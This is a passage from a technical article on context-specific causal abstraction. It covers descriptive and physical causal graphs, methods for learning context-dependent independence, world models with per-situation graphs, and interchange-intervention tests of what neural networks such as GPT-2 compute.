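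ω(i, then j) = ω(i), then ω(j).

Requiring ω to preserve combinations makes sense only if its domain is closed under combination. If the domain contains i and j, it must also contain the result of doing one after the other. If ω preserves combinations, it also preserves order. Lorenz and Tull state that every constructive abstraction preserves combinations, because its interventions set whole blocks and the blocks never overlap.

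The monitors show how a concept that depends on context can satisfy the weaker requirement and violate the stronger one.

| Low-level intervention | High-level counterpart |
|---|---|
| Put the cables straight and force screen 1 to 90 | Set patient 1's reading to 90 |
| Cross the cables | Do nothing |
| Do the first, then the second | Set patient 2's reading to 90 |

Each of these is correct on its own. Crossing the cables by itself doesn't change either patient's reading, because each reading moves to the other screen. But if someone has already forced screen 1 to 90, crossing the cables moves the false reading from patient 1 to patient 2. In the high-level model, crossing the cables corresponds to doing nothing, so patient 1's reading stays at 90. A user who applied ω one step at a time would therefore attribute the false reading to the wrong patient.

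We can fix this by limiting the domain of ω to interventions that cannot change the context. For example, we can restrict the low-level model to straight cables and allow any interventions on the screens. Combining two of these interventions gives another intervention on the screens, and the high-level model handles every sequence correctly. We can do the same for crossed cables, with a different τ and ω.

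Lorenz and Tull's account, which uses category theory (the mathematics of processes and how they fit together), also helps explain why such concepts fit poorly into constructive abstraction. They distinguish two directions for translating interventions. In a downward abstraction, we can name the low-level counterpart of each high-level intervention before choosing any values. For example, intervening on calories means intervening on carbohydrate, fat and protein, whatever the amounts. Constructive abstraction is downward. In an upward abstraction, we start from a specific low-level intervention, and a partial map ω gives its high-level image. The reading for patient 1 has no fixed screen to name in advance, so only an upward abstraction can accommodate it. Once we restrict the model to one position of the cables, the screen is fixed and a downward abstraction works too.

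When a sequence passes from one context to another, we have to go back to the low-level state and apply the new context's map to it, because the high-level state in the old context may not determine the one in the new context. For example, if all we know is that two dials add up to 3, we cannot tell whether their difference is 1 or −1.

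## Has the mechanism changed, or only the data?

Suppose a mountain stream gets its water from a spring and, when the temperature is above freezing, from melting snow. In the winter records the temperature never rises above freezing, so the flow is independent of the temperature in winter but not in summer. This is a context-specific independence, with the season as the context. Rabel, Günther and colleagues give this example in abstract form in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) and point out that the mechanism is the same in both seasons. Snow melts above freezing in any month, so if someone raised the temperature to 10°C in January, the flow would rise.

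Now suppose that every winter a farmer opens a ditch that would carry away any meltwater before it reached the stream. The winter records would look the same, but heating the snow would no longer raise the flow. So independence in one context can mean either that a mechanism is switched off there or only that the data never include the values at which it matters.

This affects abstraction because a coarse concept is exact in a context only if the interventions it merges have the same effects there. The winter records might lead us to merge all temperatures into a single value. That is safe if the ditch is in place. Without the ditch, the merged concept predicts correctly while the snow stays frozen but fails if someone heats it.

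### Descriptive and physical graphs

Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, separate the two cases by defining two graphs for the same context. Both graphs start from the functions of a structural causal model. An arrow runs from X to Y if the function for Y changes with X, while Y's other parents stay fixed, somewhere among the states under consideration. Write G[F, Q] for the graph we get from the functions F and the states in the support of a distribution Q. If R is the context variable, V stands for all the variables, and F_r is the set of functions with R held at r, then

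descriptive graph = G[F_r, P(V | R = r)]

physical graph = G[F_r, P(V)].

The descriptive graph is based only on the states that occur in the context, while the physical graph is based on the states that occur in any context. Since R is constant within a context, arrows to and from R would disappear from both graphs, so Günther and colleagues add them back. They also use a union graph, which is the ordinary causal graph for all the data.

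| Graph for winter | States considered | Temperature → flow, no ditch | Temperature → flow, with ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Those that occur in winter | Absent | Absent |
| Physical | Those that occur in any season | Present | Absent |
| Union | Those that occur in any season, with the season free to vary | Present | Present |

Every arrow in the descriptive graph is also in the physical graph, and every arrow in the physical graph is also in the union graph.

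The descriptive graph shows what we need in order to describe one context by itself. For example, there is no point in fitting a curve of flow against temperature to the winter records. The physical graph shows whether a relationship learned in other contexts still applies in this one, so Rabel and colleagues also call it the transfer graph. The descriptive graph is enough to predict what happens when the snow cools from −5 to −10 degrees, but we need the physical graph to predict the effect of heating it to 10 degrees. Neither graph covers a temperature that occurs in no season, such as 60 degrees.

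A labelled graph cannot record the winter independence when there is no ditch, because the season is not a parent of the flow. Rabel and colleagues note that their graphs can show arrows that disappear because of a context variable several steps away.

They apply the same idea to neural networks. In a dense network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so the causal graph has all possible arrows between neighbouring layers and explains very little. If we restrict the inputs to pictures of cats, many units stay in a range where their output hardly changes, and many arrows vanish from the descriptive graph. These arrows are still in the physical graph, because the weights are the same for every picture and no internal unit receives the label "cat" as an input. Forcing a unit to a value it never takes on cat pictures may make one of these arrows active again, and a simple explanation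 that was correct for cat pictures may then give a wrong prediction.

### When data can tell the graphs apart

The easiest case is when the contexts overlap. If a few winter days are warm enough for snow to melt, we can compare them with summer days at the same temperature. The flow rises on those winter days unless the ditch is there.

If the values of X in the two contexts don't overlap, the data may be compatible with both a changed mechanism and an unchanged one. Jørgensen and colleagues give a minimal example. Without an action, X is always 0, and Y is 1 with probability .4. An action sets X to 1, and Y is then 1 with probability .6. We can't tell from these data whether Y always responds to X in this way or whether the action also changed Y's mechanism, because nobody has observed Y at X = 1 without the action.

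The rest of the causal graph can sometimes help. A mechanism that changes with the context must have the context variable among its inputs. If R is not a parent of Y, then no arrow into Y can have changed physically. Rabel and colleagues extend the winter example with a measured variable between the season and the temperature, which we can take to be hours of daylight:

season → daylight → temperature → flow

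Independence tests on the data show no link between temperature and flow in winter. They also show no direct link between season and flow, since the season adds no information about the flow once we know the temperature. The missing winter link is therefore no evidence that the melting mechanism has changed, and the difference between the seasons must come from the temperatures themselves.

This argument has a limit that matters for planning interventions. Suppose the ditch exists but winter temperatures never rise above freezing. Any winter and summer days with the same temperature are then below freezing, when there is no meltwater to divert. The season still adds no information once we know the temperature, so the tests give the same results as they would without the ditch. Rabel and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that no rival set of mechanisms, with different parents, would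 fit the data equally well. They keep an arrow in the physical graph until there is evidence against it, reasoning that causal mechanisms are usually stable. That default is sensible, but it could mislead someone trying to get more water in January.

We can get direct evidence of a physical change when the context is a parent of Y and shares no causes with Y's other parents. Suppose the farmer tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to open the ditch. The range of temperatures is then the same on days with the ditch open as on days with it closed. If the flow responds to temperature only when the ditch is closed, a difference in temperature range cannot be the reason, so the mechanism must have changed.

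For cases in between, Rabel and colleagues sketch a statistical test:

1. Learn how Y depends on X from data that show the dependence.
2. Take values of X like those in the context where the dependence vanished, and generate values of Y as if the learned mechanism still applied.
3. Repeat this many times, and run the original independence test on each simulated data set.
4. If the test usually finds independence in the simulated data too, the range of X is enough to explain what happened. If it usually finds dependence, the mechanism or the noise in Y has probably changed.

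Rabel and colleagues illustrate the test with a solar-powered weather station. The direction of the station's panels normally affects how much power they produce. One day the direction stops making a difference, and an engineer repairs the pointing mechanism. Data collected at night show the same independence. Simulated data for the night would also show no dependence, because there is no light, so the arrow stays in the physical graph. Simulated data for the day would show a clear dependence, so its absence from the real data indicates a fault. The test depends on how well the mechanism was learned in step 1, and they acknowledge that learning it well enough is very difficult in practice.

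With limited data, a test can miss a real dependence even where the mechanism is not completely flat, if X varies too little compared with the noise in Y. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) presents descriptive changes as cases in which a context concentrates the observations where the mechanism is flat or nearly flat.

Choosing a better context variable can remove the ambiguity. Günther and colleagues observe that examples like this lack information about whether the temperature is above the threshold. If we use "below freezing" as the context instead of "winter", we can write the meltwater as a term that this variable switches on and off. The descriptive and physical graphs then agree, at least if there is no ditch. The new context also correctly describes when the independence holds, which includes a cold day in June but not a warm day in January.

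### The puzzle of the equal inputs

The winter records lack some temperatures altogether. Data can also include every value of each variable and still lack some combinations, and then a high-level model can credit the wrong variable. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks by their internal workings.)

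A small network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. X₁ determines a middle variable, which determines the output. X₂ does not affect the output. In all the data we consider, the two inputs are equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The high-level model is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. The abstraction map τ sends the middle variable and the output to their counterparts in the chain, but it sets the chain's first variable from X₂, the input that has no effect. The formal test compares the two models on each permitted input, with and without an intervention on the middle variable.

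| Inputs (X₁, X₂) | Middle variable | Network's state after applying τ | High-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Left alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Forced to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Left alone | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Forced to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not in the data | Left alone | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The high-level model passes on every permitted input, although it attributes X₁'s effect to X₂. The error appears only when the inputs differ. The post argues that similar definitions, including one by Geiger and colleagues, have the same weakness.

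One reader replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. Whenever a high-level model of a network passes our tests on n inputs, we can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but adds 1 to all its results on any other input. The high-level model passes the same tests on the second network, then fails on the next input. The post's author agreed and gave a similar construction. No test on a limited set of inputs can guarantee anything about the others, and the author thinks people who study networks should consider more carefully which assumptions would justify their methods.

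Another reader suggested attaching the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on inputs designed to fool them. It would be a pity to reject every explanation of typical behavior for that reason, so an explanation should come with a statement of the inputs it covers.

The author answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but does not make the explanation good, even for equal inputs. We study mechanisms because they tell us more than a list of inputs and outputs. For example, if we discover that a network adds two numbers, we can predict its output for pairs that nobody has tried. A model that credits X₂ misdescribes how the network works, and the failure at (1, 0) only reveals the error.

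The author is right about this particular model, but a small change to the suggested condition largely solves the problem. Saying that X₂ causes the output normally implies that changing X₂ while leaving X₁ as it is would change the output. Such a change makes the inputs unequal, so the claim is about a case that the condition excludes. As long as the inputs stay equal, the data and the permitted interventions give no reason to prefer X₂ to X₁. We could instead call the start of the chain "the value that both inputs share", and let an intervention on it set both inputs together. The high-level model then predicts the results of all these interventions correctly without specifying which input affects the output. This explanation is less informative than one that names X₁, but it is not false.

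In a related example from Rabel and colleagues, Y is a function of X, but within each context X stays in a range where that function is constant. The two contexts have different ranges, so Y is also a function of the context alone. Both {X} and {context} therefore fit the data as the set of Y's parents, and choosing the smallest set can't decide between them because each has one member. Rabel and colleagues exclude this case too, through their assumption about rival mechanisms. With a network, we can test instead of assuming, because we can feed it unequal inputs even if they never occur in use.

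### When the context has causes of its own

So far the context has been something like the season, which nothing else in the model affects. If other variables affect it, looking at one context can create dependence between them. Geiger and Heckerman add two independent reports to the story of the guard, one pointing to military reasons for spying and the other to economic reasons:

military reasons → kind of person ← economic reasons

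The kind of person is a collider, so the two reasons become dependent once we know that the person is a spy, just as HDL and LDL were dependent among heart patients. If a spy comes and there are no economic reasons, military reasons become more likely.

A model built only from the days with spies needs an arrow between the economic and military reasons for spying, although the full network has none. Anyone who read this arrow as causal would expect removing the economic reasons to create military ones.

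The same thing happens in climate data. Günther and colleagues consider soil that may be wet or dry. Rain affects how wet the soil is, and so does latent heat flux, the heat that evaporating water carries away. Researchers who study only dry soil will find a spurious correlation between rain and latent heat flux. They have a good reason to study dry soil separately, because soil moisture and heat affect each other in a feedback loop only when the soil is dry. So they cannot simply pool all the data to avoid the problem, because pooling would hide this difference between wet and dry soil.

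The descriptive graph has no arrow for the spurious correlation because it is defined in terms of functions, not correlations. For the same reason, it can differ from the graph that ordinary independence tests find in data from one context. Rabel and colleagues also construct a case in which one cause of the context normally affects another, but not in a particular context. Selecting that context makes the two causes dependent again, and no independence test on the data can reveal that the arrow is inactive.

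This problem doesn't arise if the context variable has no parents, which is why a multinet works best in that case. If it has parents, Geiger and Heckerman suggest splitting the task. In the guard's story, we first use a small network without gender and badges to work out from the two reports how likely each kind of person is. We then interpret gender and badges using the separate networks for spies, visitors and workers, which leave out the reports. This works well if the reports are related to gender and badges only through the kind of person.

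### Interventions that change the context

If the context is "below freezing", heating the snow to 10 degrees changes the context. If the context is "winter", heating the snow doesn't change the context, but it takes the temperature outside the range of the winter data. In either case, we can't use the independence to predict the result. The advantage of using "below freezing" is that we can see this problem before heating the snow.

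An intervention can also force a system into a context when the system would never have entered it by itself. Rabel and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can picture as a pump that fills a tank. The pump runs only while the water is below the full mark, so the tank never overflows, and the records show no connection between the water level and how much water is on the floor. If someone forces the pump to run when the tank is full, the tank overflows, and the higher the water was, the more ends up on the floor.

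The arrow from the water level to the spill is missing from the descriptive graph for "pump on". It is also missing from the physical graph and the union graph, because no context contains a full tank with the pump running. For such cases, Rabel and colleagues define a counterfactual graph, which is based on the states that would occur if someone forced the context variable to a given value. This graph can have arrows that the union graph lacks, and finding them may take an experiment. A model of the days when the pump happens to be on may therefore not describe what happens when we turn it on.

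Switching contexts can cause problems even if each context is familiar. Rabel and colleagues mention a crossroads where the traffic lights let cars through in one direction and then the other. Just after the lights change, some cars from the old direction are still on the crossing. This is normal in the old context but unusual in the new one, so a model based on the usual traffic in the new context may not cover it.

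### Before using a local abstraction to predict an intervention

Let C = c be the context, and let S be the set of low-level states for which someone has checked the high-level model, either by experiment or by examining the mechanisms. We can then require the following of an intervention i:

for every state the system may be in when C = c, the state that i produces also has C = c and belongs to S.

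Cooling the snow from −5 to −10 degrees meets this requirement if we know the winter data well, and heating it to 10 degrees does not. In the puzzle, setting both inputs to 1 meets it. Setting only X₂ to 1 fails, because when X₁ is 0 it produces the unequal pair (0, 1). Several conditions on the context follow from this requirement or have to accompany it:

1. We must be able to tell that C = c before we act, which rules out a context such as "cases where the concept works".
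2. The intervention must leave C alone. This is easiest to guarantee if C has no causes in the low-level model, since we can then change it only by setting it directly. Otherwise we have to follow the arrows from the variables we set and check whether any of them leads to C.
3. S must contain the combinations of values that the intervention produces. It isn't enough that each value occurs somewhere in the data. States from other contexts can count if there is good evidence that the relevant mechanisms are the same in this one.
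4. If C has causes, the arrows of the high-level model must not come from correlations within the context alone. We need experiments, known mechanisms or an analysis that allows for the selection.
5. These conditions must hold for every action that we count as carrying out the intervention.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a causal model can be correct for every environment in which researchers have observed a system and still mispredict the effects of other actions that count as the same interventions. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about all possible actions, including ones nobody has tried. Jørgensen and colleagues' example from AI is making a language model more honest. Developers might use human feedback on its answers or train it with a written set of principles, and there is no agreed sense in which these are the same intervention.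 Either might also change other attributes of the model, including some that define the context.

The map ω does not settle this question, because it only matches low-level interventions with high-level ones. To decide whether an action carries out a particular low-level intervention, we seem to need a still more detailed model, and so on. Jørgensen and colleagues think artificial neural networks are an exception, because engineers build a network as a causal model and it is clear what it means to set a neuron's activation. The fifth condition is therefore much easier to meet for these interventions than for diets or training methods. Researchers still have to check the third condition, since a new activation may be ordinary by itself yet never occur together with the network's other activations in that context.

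## How can the relevant contexts be found?

Anyone who has the wiring diagram of the air-conditioned house can name its contexts. Most systems have no such diagram, and there are too many possible contexts to try them all. If a variable has five yes/no parents, each arrow into it has 16 contexts, one for each assignment to the other four parents, so it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible labels. Researchers have developed several ways to learn contexts from data without trying every label.

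### Scoring labelled graphs

Pensar and colleagues learn a labelled graph from a complete table of discrete data. They score each graph by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the data under that graph, averaged over all the values the graph's conditional probabilities might have. A formula gives this average directly from counts, after pooling the counts for any parent values that the labels make equivalent.

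The first number already favors graphs with few parameters, so it might seem to be enough. But labels make extra arrows cheap, because a graph with many arrows and many labels can still have few parameters. With limited data, the first number alone tends to pick dense graphs with false arrows. The prior therefore penalises labels:

prior ∝ κᵐ, where m is the number of parameters that the labels remove and 0 < κ ≤ 1.

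In the guard's story, the labels reduce the model from 11 numbers to 9, so the prior contributes κ². If κ = 0.1, the data have to favor the labelled graph by more than 100 to 1. A κ close to zero gives an ordinary Bayesian network, and κ = 1 removes the penalty.

The search adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. For each set of arrows, it adds contexts to the labels one by one, choosing the addition that raises the score most, until no addition raises it. To choose κ, Pensar and colleagues learn a graph from nine tenths of the data and check how well it predicts the rest.

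They tried this on records of 1,841 people with six yes/no risk factors for heart disease, such as smoking and high blood pressure. The best κ, 0.3, gave a graph with six arrows and 12 parameters, compared with 14 for the same arrows without labels. At κ = 0.5 the graph had seven arrows, its labels cut the parameters from 18 to 11, and it predicted slightly worse. On artificial data from a labelled graph with 20 arrows, the search recovered the right arrows from 2,000 cases when it could use labels, but needed 4,000 without them.

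Another of their tests used data generated from an ordinary network with no context-specific independence built in. With 1,000 cases, the chosen model still had labels that removed 24 parameters, and it was closer to the true distribution than the best model without labels. When data are scarce, treating similar probabilities as equal can improve predictions even if they are not equal, so a label that helps prediction may be false.

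### A context variable with causes of its own

Günther and colleagues assume that someone has already measured the context variable R, but allow other variables to affect it. They modify the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning causal graphs from independence tests. PC starts with a line between every two variables. It removes a line when it finds a set S of other variables that makes the two independent, and then works out as many arrow directions as it can. Günther and colleagues add a rule about which data to use:

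- If S includes R, run the test only on data from the context R = r.
- If S does not include R, run the test on the data from all contexts together.

Suppose the air conditioning is more likely to be on in hot weather, and also when somebody is home, and that the weather has no effect on whether anybody is home. If we look only at the hours when it is on, cool weather makes it more likely that somebody is home. This is the selection effect we met with spies and dry soil. The rule keeps us from mistaking it for a link between the weather and being home, because we first compare the two on all the data, find no dependence and remove the line between them.

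The weather and the indoor temperature are dependent in the full data. They are independent only when S includes the air conditioning and we look at the hours when it is on, so the line between them disappears from the graph for "on" but stays in the graph for "off".

The rule works because the two kinds of link are in different parts of the graph. If R changes the mechanism behind Y, R is a parent of Y, so any set containing Y's parents includes R. Selection creates spurious links between causes of R, and we can separate those causes without using R. Günther and colleagues prove that their method finds the right connections in each context, given unlimited data. The main conditions are that there are no hidden common causes and that R is directly involved in every mechanism that changes, which also makes the descriptive and physical graphs agree.

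In simulations with eight variables, the method found fewer false links than a separate analysis of each context. But when the user did not supply the links between R and its effects, it had difficulty beating simpler methods, such as keeping only the links that appear both in the separate analyses and in an analysis of all the data. Günther and colleagues suspect the cause is the statistical tests, which have to relate continuous variables to a categorical R. A more flexible test gave fewer false links in a smaller experiment.

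### Contexts that are regions

A continuous variable hardly ever takes exactly the same value twice, so we can't collect data for a context such as X₁ = 0.3. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition*, use regions instead. In their main example, X₁ and X₂ are between 0 and 1, U is noise, and

Y = X₁ + U if X₁X₂ < ½, and Y = X₂ + U otherwise.

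Ordinary context-specific independence captures only part of this. If we fix X₁ at a value below ½, the product cannot reach ½, so Y is independent of X₂. But no fixed value of X₂ makes Y independent of X₁. With regions, we can say that Y depends only on X₁ where the product is below ½, and only on X₂ elsewhere. In general, a set of parents is irrelevant in a region if any two points in the region with the same values of the other parents give the same distribution of Y.

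We have to be careful when we use such a region to predict the effect of an intervention, because the variable that is irrelevant within the region may help to define it. Suppose X₁ = 0.6 and X₂ = 0.5, so that Y = 0.6 + U. Raising X₂ to 0.7 does not change Y. Raising it to 0.9 brings the product X₁X₂ to 0.54, which is outside the region, and Y becomes 0.9 + U.

A region can also have more than one correct description. Suppose a region consists of two separate pieces, one where X₁ and X₂ are both below ½ and one where both are above, and Y behaves differently in each. Either variable alone tells us which piece we are in, so we can drop X₁ or X₂, but not both. Hwang and colleagues prove that a region has only one correct description if every combination of values is possible and the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

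Neural contextual decomposition needs many observations of Y and its parents. It also requires knowing which variables are the parents. It trains two neural networks together. The first takes the values of all the parents and outputs a mask, a list of 1s and 0s marking which parents to keep. The second predicts Y from the kept values and the mask. It needs the mask because the same value of X₁ can imply different distributions of Y in different regions. Training adjusts both networks to make the observed values of Y as probable as possible. Afterwards, the points that receive the same mask form a region.

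In one test by Hwang and colleagues, Y had nine parents, and a different three of them mattered in each of three regions. They measured how well each method separated relevant from irrelevant parents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored between 0.96 and 0.98, depending on the shape of the regions. A mixture of several networks scored about 0.7, even though they gave it the true number of regions. Using a transformer's attention weights, which control how much each input contributes, to identify the relevant parents was no better than guessing. When the regions had different numbers of relevant parents, their method dropped to between 0.82 and 0.88, and the mixture beat it in one of the three cases.

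### When an arrow changes its type

An arrow may also stay in place while its effect changes. In a game of tag, each player's position always depends on the other's, but after a tag the chaser becomes the one who runs away. Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, describe such a system by its meta-causal state, a table that records the type of arrow from each variable to each other variable. The types could be "chasing" and "escaping", or "positive" and "negative", with a special entry for no arrow. A meta-causal model also describes how the system moves between these states.

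The machine with two dials shows why types are useful. Turning up dial B raises the reading in mode 0 and lowers it in mode 1. A labelled graph has the same arrow from B to the display in both modes, but a meta-causal state would record it as positive in mode 0 and negative in mode 1.

The state can arise within the system, without an outside switch. In Willig and colleagues' simplified model of stress, levels below 0.5 die down and levels above 0.5 reinforce themselves. A bad week can push someone over the threshold, and the stress then continues after the week ends. The same equations apply throughout, so there is no separate context variable to set, and one can change the state only by changing the stress level.

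Finding these states in data is hard even with two variables. Willig and colleagues generated points from one to four straight-line relationships, some with X causing Y and others with Y causing X, and did not label which point came from which. Their algorithm assigns the points to lines, refits the lines and repeats, starting from many random guesses. It accepts a number of lines only if the remaining errors have the expected distribution. These are the results for 100 data sets of each kind, with equally common relationships:

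| True number of relationships | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

For a whole graph, one would have to work out the parents, the mechanisms and the state behind each data point together. The problem becomes easy if any one of the three is known, but Willig and colleagues see no obvious way to solve it otherwise.

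### World models with a graph for each situation

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. In a game of billiards, any ball can hit any other, so an ordinary causal graph connects them all, but at most moments few balls are touching. Researchers have therefore built world models whose causal graph depends on the current state.

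In an early example, *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) used the attention weights of a transformer to decide which objects are interacting. When objects don't interact, their recorded states can be recombined into extra training data for an AI system. Suppose a robot's two arms are usually too far apart to affect each other. We can combine the left arm from one such moment with the right arm from another. The result never happened but obeys the same physics, as long as the arms are also far apart in the new combination. A thousand recorded moments give a million combinations.

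They tested this on a version of the video game Pong, using a fixed set of recordings. With 25,000 recorded steps, the average success rate rose from 13% to 44% when they added an equal number of recombined steps. Adding data from a learned simulator instead raised it to 19%. With 250,000 recorded steps, the gain from recombined steps was smaller, from 78% to 85%.

The recombined parts must have the same mechanisms as well as the same graph. Pitis and colleagues imagine two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within either room the floor never changes, so the local graphs leave it out and look the same. But a robot slides differently on ice, so copying its movement from the icy room into the other would produce false data.

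We can't tell from a graph for one moment which other situations it holds in. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) divides all combinations of states and actions into a limited number of regions, usually 16, and learns one graph for each. A neural network assigns each situation to a region, and the world model predicts the next state using only the arrows in that region's graph. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises arrows, so a division is useful only if it lets some arrows be removed. For a household robot, separating "door open" from "door closed" lets the "door closed" graph leave out the objects in the other room, while separating "lights on" from "lights off" removes nothing. Hwang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best-scoring division recovers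 the true contexts if it has at least as many regions as there are contexts, though training may not reach the best score.

One of their tests has ten objects, each in one of five colors, and the aim is to match a set of target colors. Changing one object's color also changes others. Normally each object's color depends on the colors of all the earlier objects, but when the first object is red, the other colors depend only on it. In the final test the first object was always red, and the system received corrupted colors for some of the others.

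| World model | Reward in training | Two corrupted objects | Six corrupted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 19.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| True graph for all contexts together | 19.6 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Separate graph for each situation | 19.3 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| One graph for each region | 19.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 |

Knowing the true overall graph (second row) helped only a little, because that graph includes the arrows from the corrupted objects. In a second test, a robot arm had to reach a ball that a magnetic box sometimes attracted. At test time, the box had no effect on the ball but was in an unfamiliar place. The regional method scored 4.8 and the method with a graph for each situation scored 1.3, compared with about 8.5 for both in training. The regional method's results varied widely between runs.

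*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) returned to a separate graph for each moment but changed how a transformer learns it. Ordinary attention can spread small weights over irrelevant objects, so no cutoff reliably separates real links from false ones. In SPARTAN, each link is either on or off. Information can also pass from one object to another through a third as it moves through the network's layers, so the program counts all the routes between two objects. Training then removes as many routes as it can without making predictions worse than those of a fully connected model.

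Lei and colleagues compared the learned graphs with the true ones by counting the arrows that would have to change. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, SPARTAN was wrong by 1.2 arrows on average. An ordinary transformer was wrong by 6.3, even with a cutoff chosen using the true graphs, and a model with one fixed graph was wrong by 8.8. SPARTAN also predicted slightly better than both. On recordings of real traffic, it predicted about as well as the transformer, and its graphs were closer to human judgments about which vehicles mattered. Those judgments are subjective, but removing the vehicles that people considered irrelevant changed the transformer's error by about a third and SPARTAN's by less than 22%.

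In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), an agent intervenes to discover how the causal graph depends on the context, instead of learning only from recordings. When the researchers allowed for two hidden states, it learned two distinct causal patterns. *Causal Process Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to build a new graph at each time step from what is currently visible. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains the behavior of already trained agents, including some that play a small strategy game. It combines one graph for overall behavior with smaller local models that usually keep only some of the variables.

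### What somebody has to supply

| Method | Supplied beforehand | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring labelled graphs | All the variables, with discrete values | Arrows and their labels |
| Adaptive PC algorithm | All the variables, including the context variable | A graph for each context |
| Neural contextual decomposition | The parents of Y | Regions, and the parents that matter in each |
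| Discovery of meta-causal states | Two variables with straight-line relationships | How many relationships there are |
| Recombining recordings | A division of the state into objects | Which objects interact at a given moment |
| Fine-grained causal dynamics learning | State variables that are fully observed | Regions, and a graph for each |
| SPARTAN | Separate descriptions of the objects | A graph for each moment |

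In every row, somebody has already chosen the variables. Even when SPARTAN starts from images, Lei and colleagues gave it each object's outline in the simulated tasks. They suggest that preferring few arrows might help a system discover good variables, but leave this to future work.

The methods mostly look for arrows that vanish. On the machine with two dials, both dials affect the display in every mode, so these methods would not find the total or the difference. But if someone first replaced the dials in the data with the total and the remaining detail, several of the methods could in principle detect the modes in which the detail no longer affects the display. They could therefore help us learn where a proposed concept is exact, but a person or another method would have to propose the concept.

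## Does a neural network use different concepts for different inputs?

As the cat pictures showed, many of a neural network's connections may make no difference on some inputs. The clearest case is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the sum is well below zero, a small change in any input leaves the output at zero, so the arrows into the unit are vacuous in that region of input values. GPT-2, the older language model in several experiments below, has a smoother unit, so its arrows can become very weak but not quite vacuous.

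*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that includes a pair of ReLU units. One computes ReLU(X₁ − X₂) and the other computes ReLU(X₂ − X₁). Inputs of 5 and 3 give outputs of 2 and 0, while inputs of 3 and 5 give 0 and 2. The size of the difference between X₁ and X₂ is therefore the first unit's output when X₁ is larger and the second unit's output when X₂ is larger. But the sum of the two outputs equals the size of the difference in both cases, so a single concept spread over both units works for every input.

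Mixture-of-experts networks switch off much larger parts. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. While the router's selection stays the same, nothing inside an unselected expert affects the output, so that expert's incoming connections are vacuous however much we change its inputs. The selection is a convenient context because we can read it off, but it depends on the input, so an intervention earlier in the network may change it.

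The right concept can change with the context even when no arrow is vacuous. On the machine with two dials, it changed with the mode although both dials always mattered. All this shows that a network could use different concepts for different inputs, but researchers have to intervene on trained networks to find out whether it does.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

The standard test is the interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the source, and record part of its activity. Then we run it on another input, the base, overwrite the same part with the recorded values, and finish the run. If that part represents a variable in our high-level model, the network's output should match the high-level model's output when we copy that variable's value from source to base.

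*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) gives an example with addition. Suppose we hypothesize that a network adding X, Y and Z first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. To test this, we run the network on a base input, 4 + 2 + 8, where P is 6, and a source input, 3 + 9 + 7, where P is 11. We then copy the activity that supposedly represents P from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 11 + 8 = 19 instead of 14. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted output.

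Swapped values are easier to interpret than arbitrary numbers forced into a network. Each one comes from a real input, so we can use the high-level model to work out what it should mean.

We still have to decide which part of the activity to copy. The activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, and a concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many of them. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for directions in the space of all such lists. If the matrix R reads off a list's position along k perpendicular directions, the activity after a swap is

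h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

This swap moves the base to the source's position along those k directions and changes nothing else. Training adjusts the directions, with the network's weights fixed, until the outputs after swaps agree with the high-level model as often as possible. The resulting match between a variable and a set of directions is called an alignment. High agreement on the training swaps is weak evidence for the alignment, because the directions were chosen to maximise that agreement.

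### A network halfway through a sum

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It solved all 1,000 problems. They then investigated what the network had computed by each layer, using seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable P.

| P | What the network would have done by that layer |
|---|---|
| X, Y or Z | Nothing yet |
| X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z | Added two of the numbers |
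| X + Y + Z | Finished |

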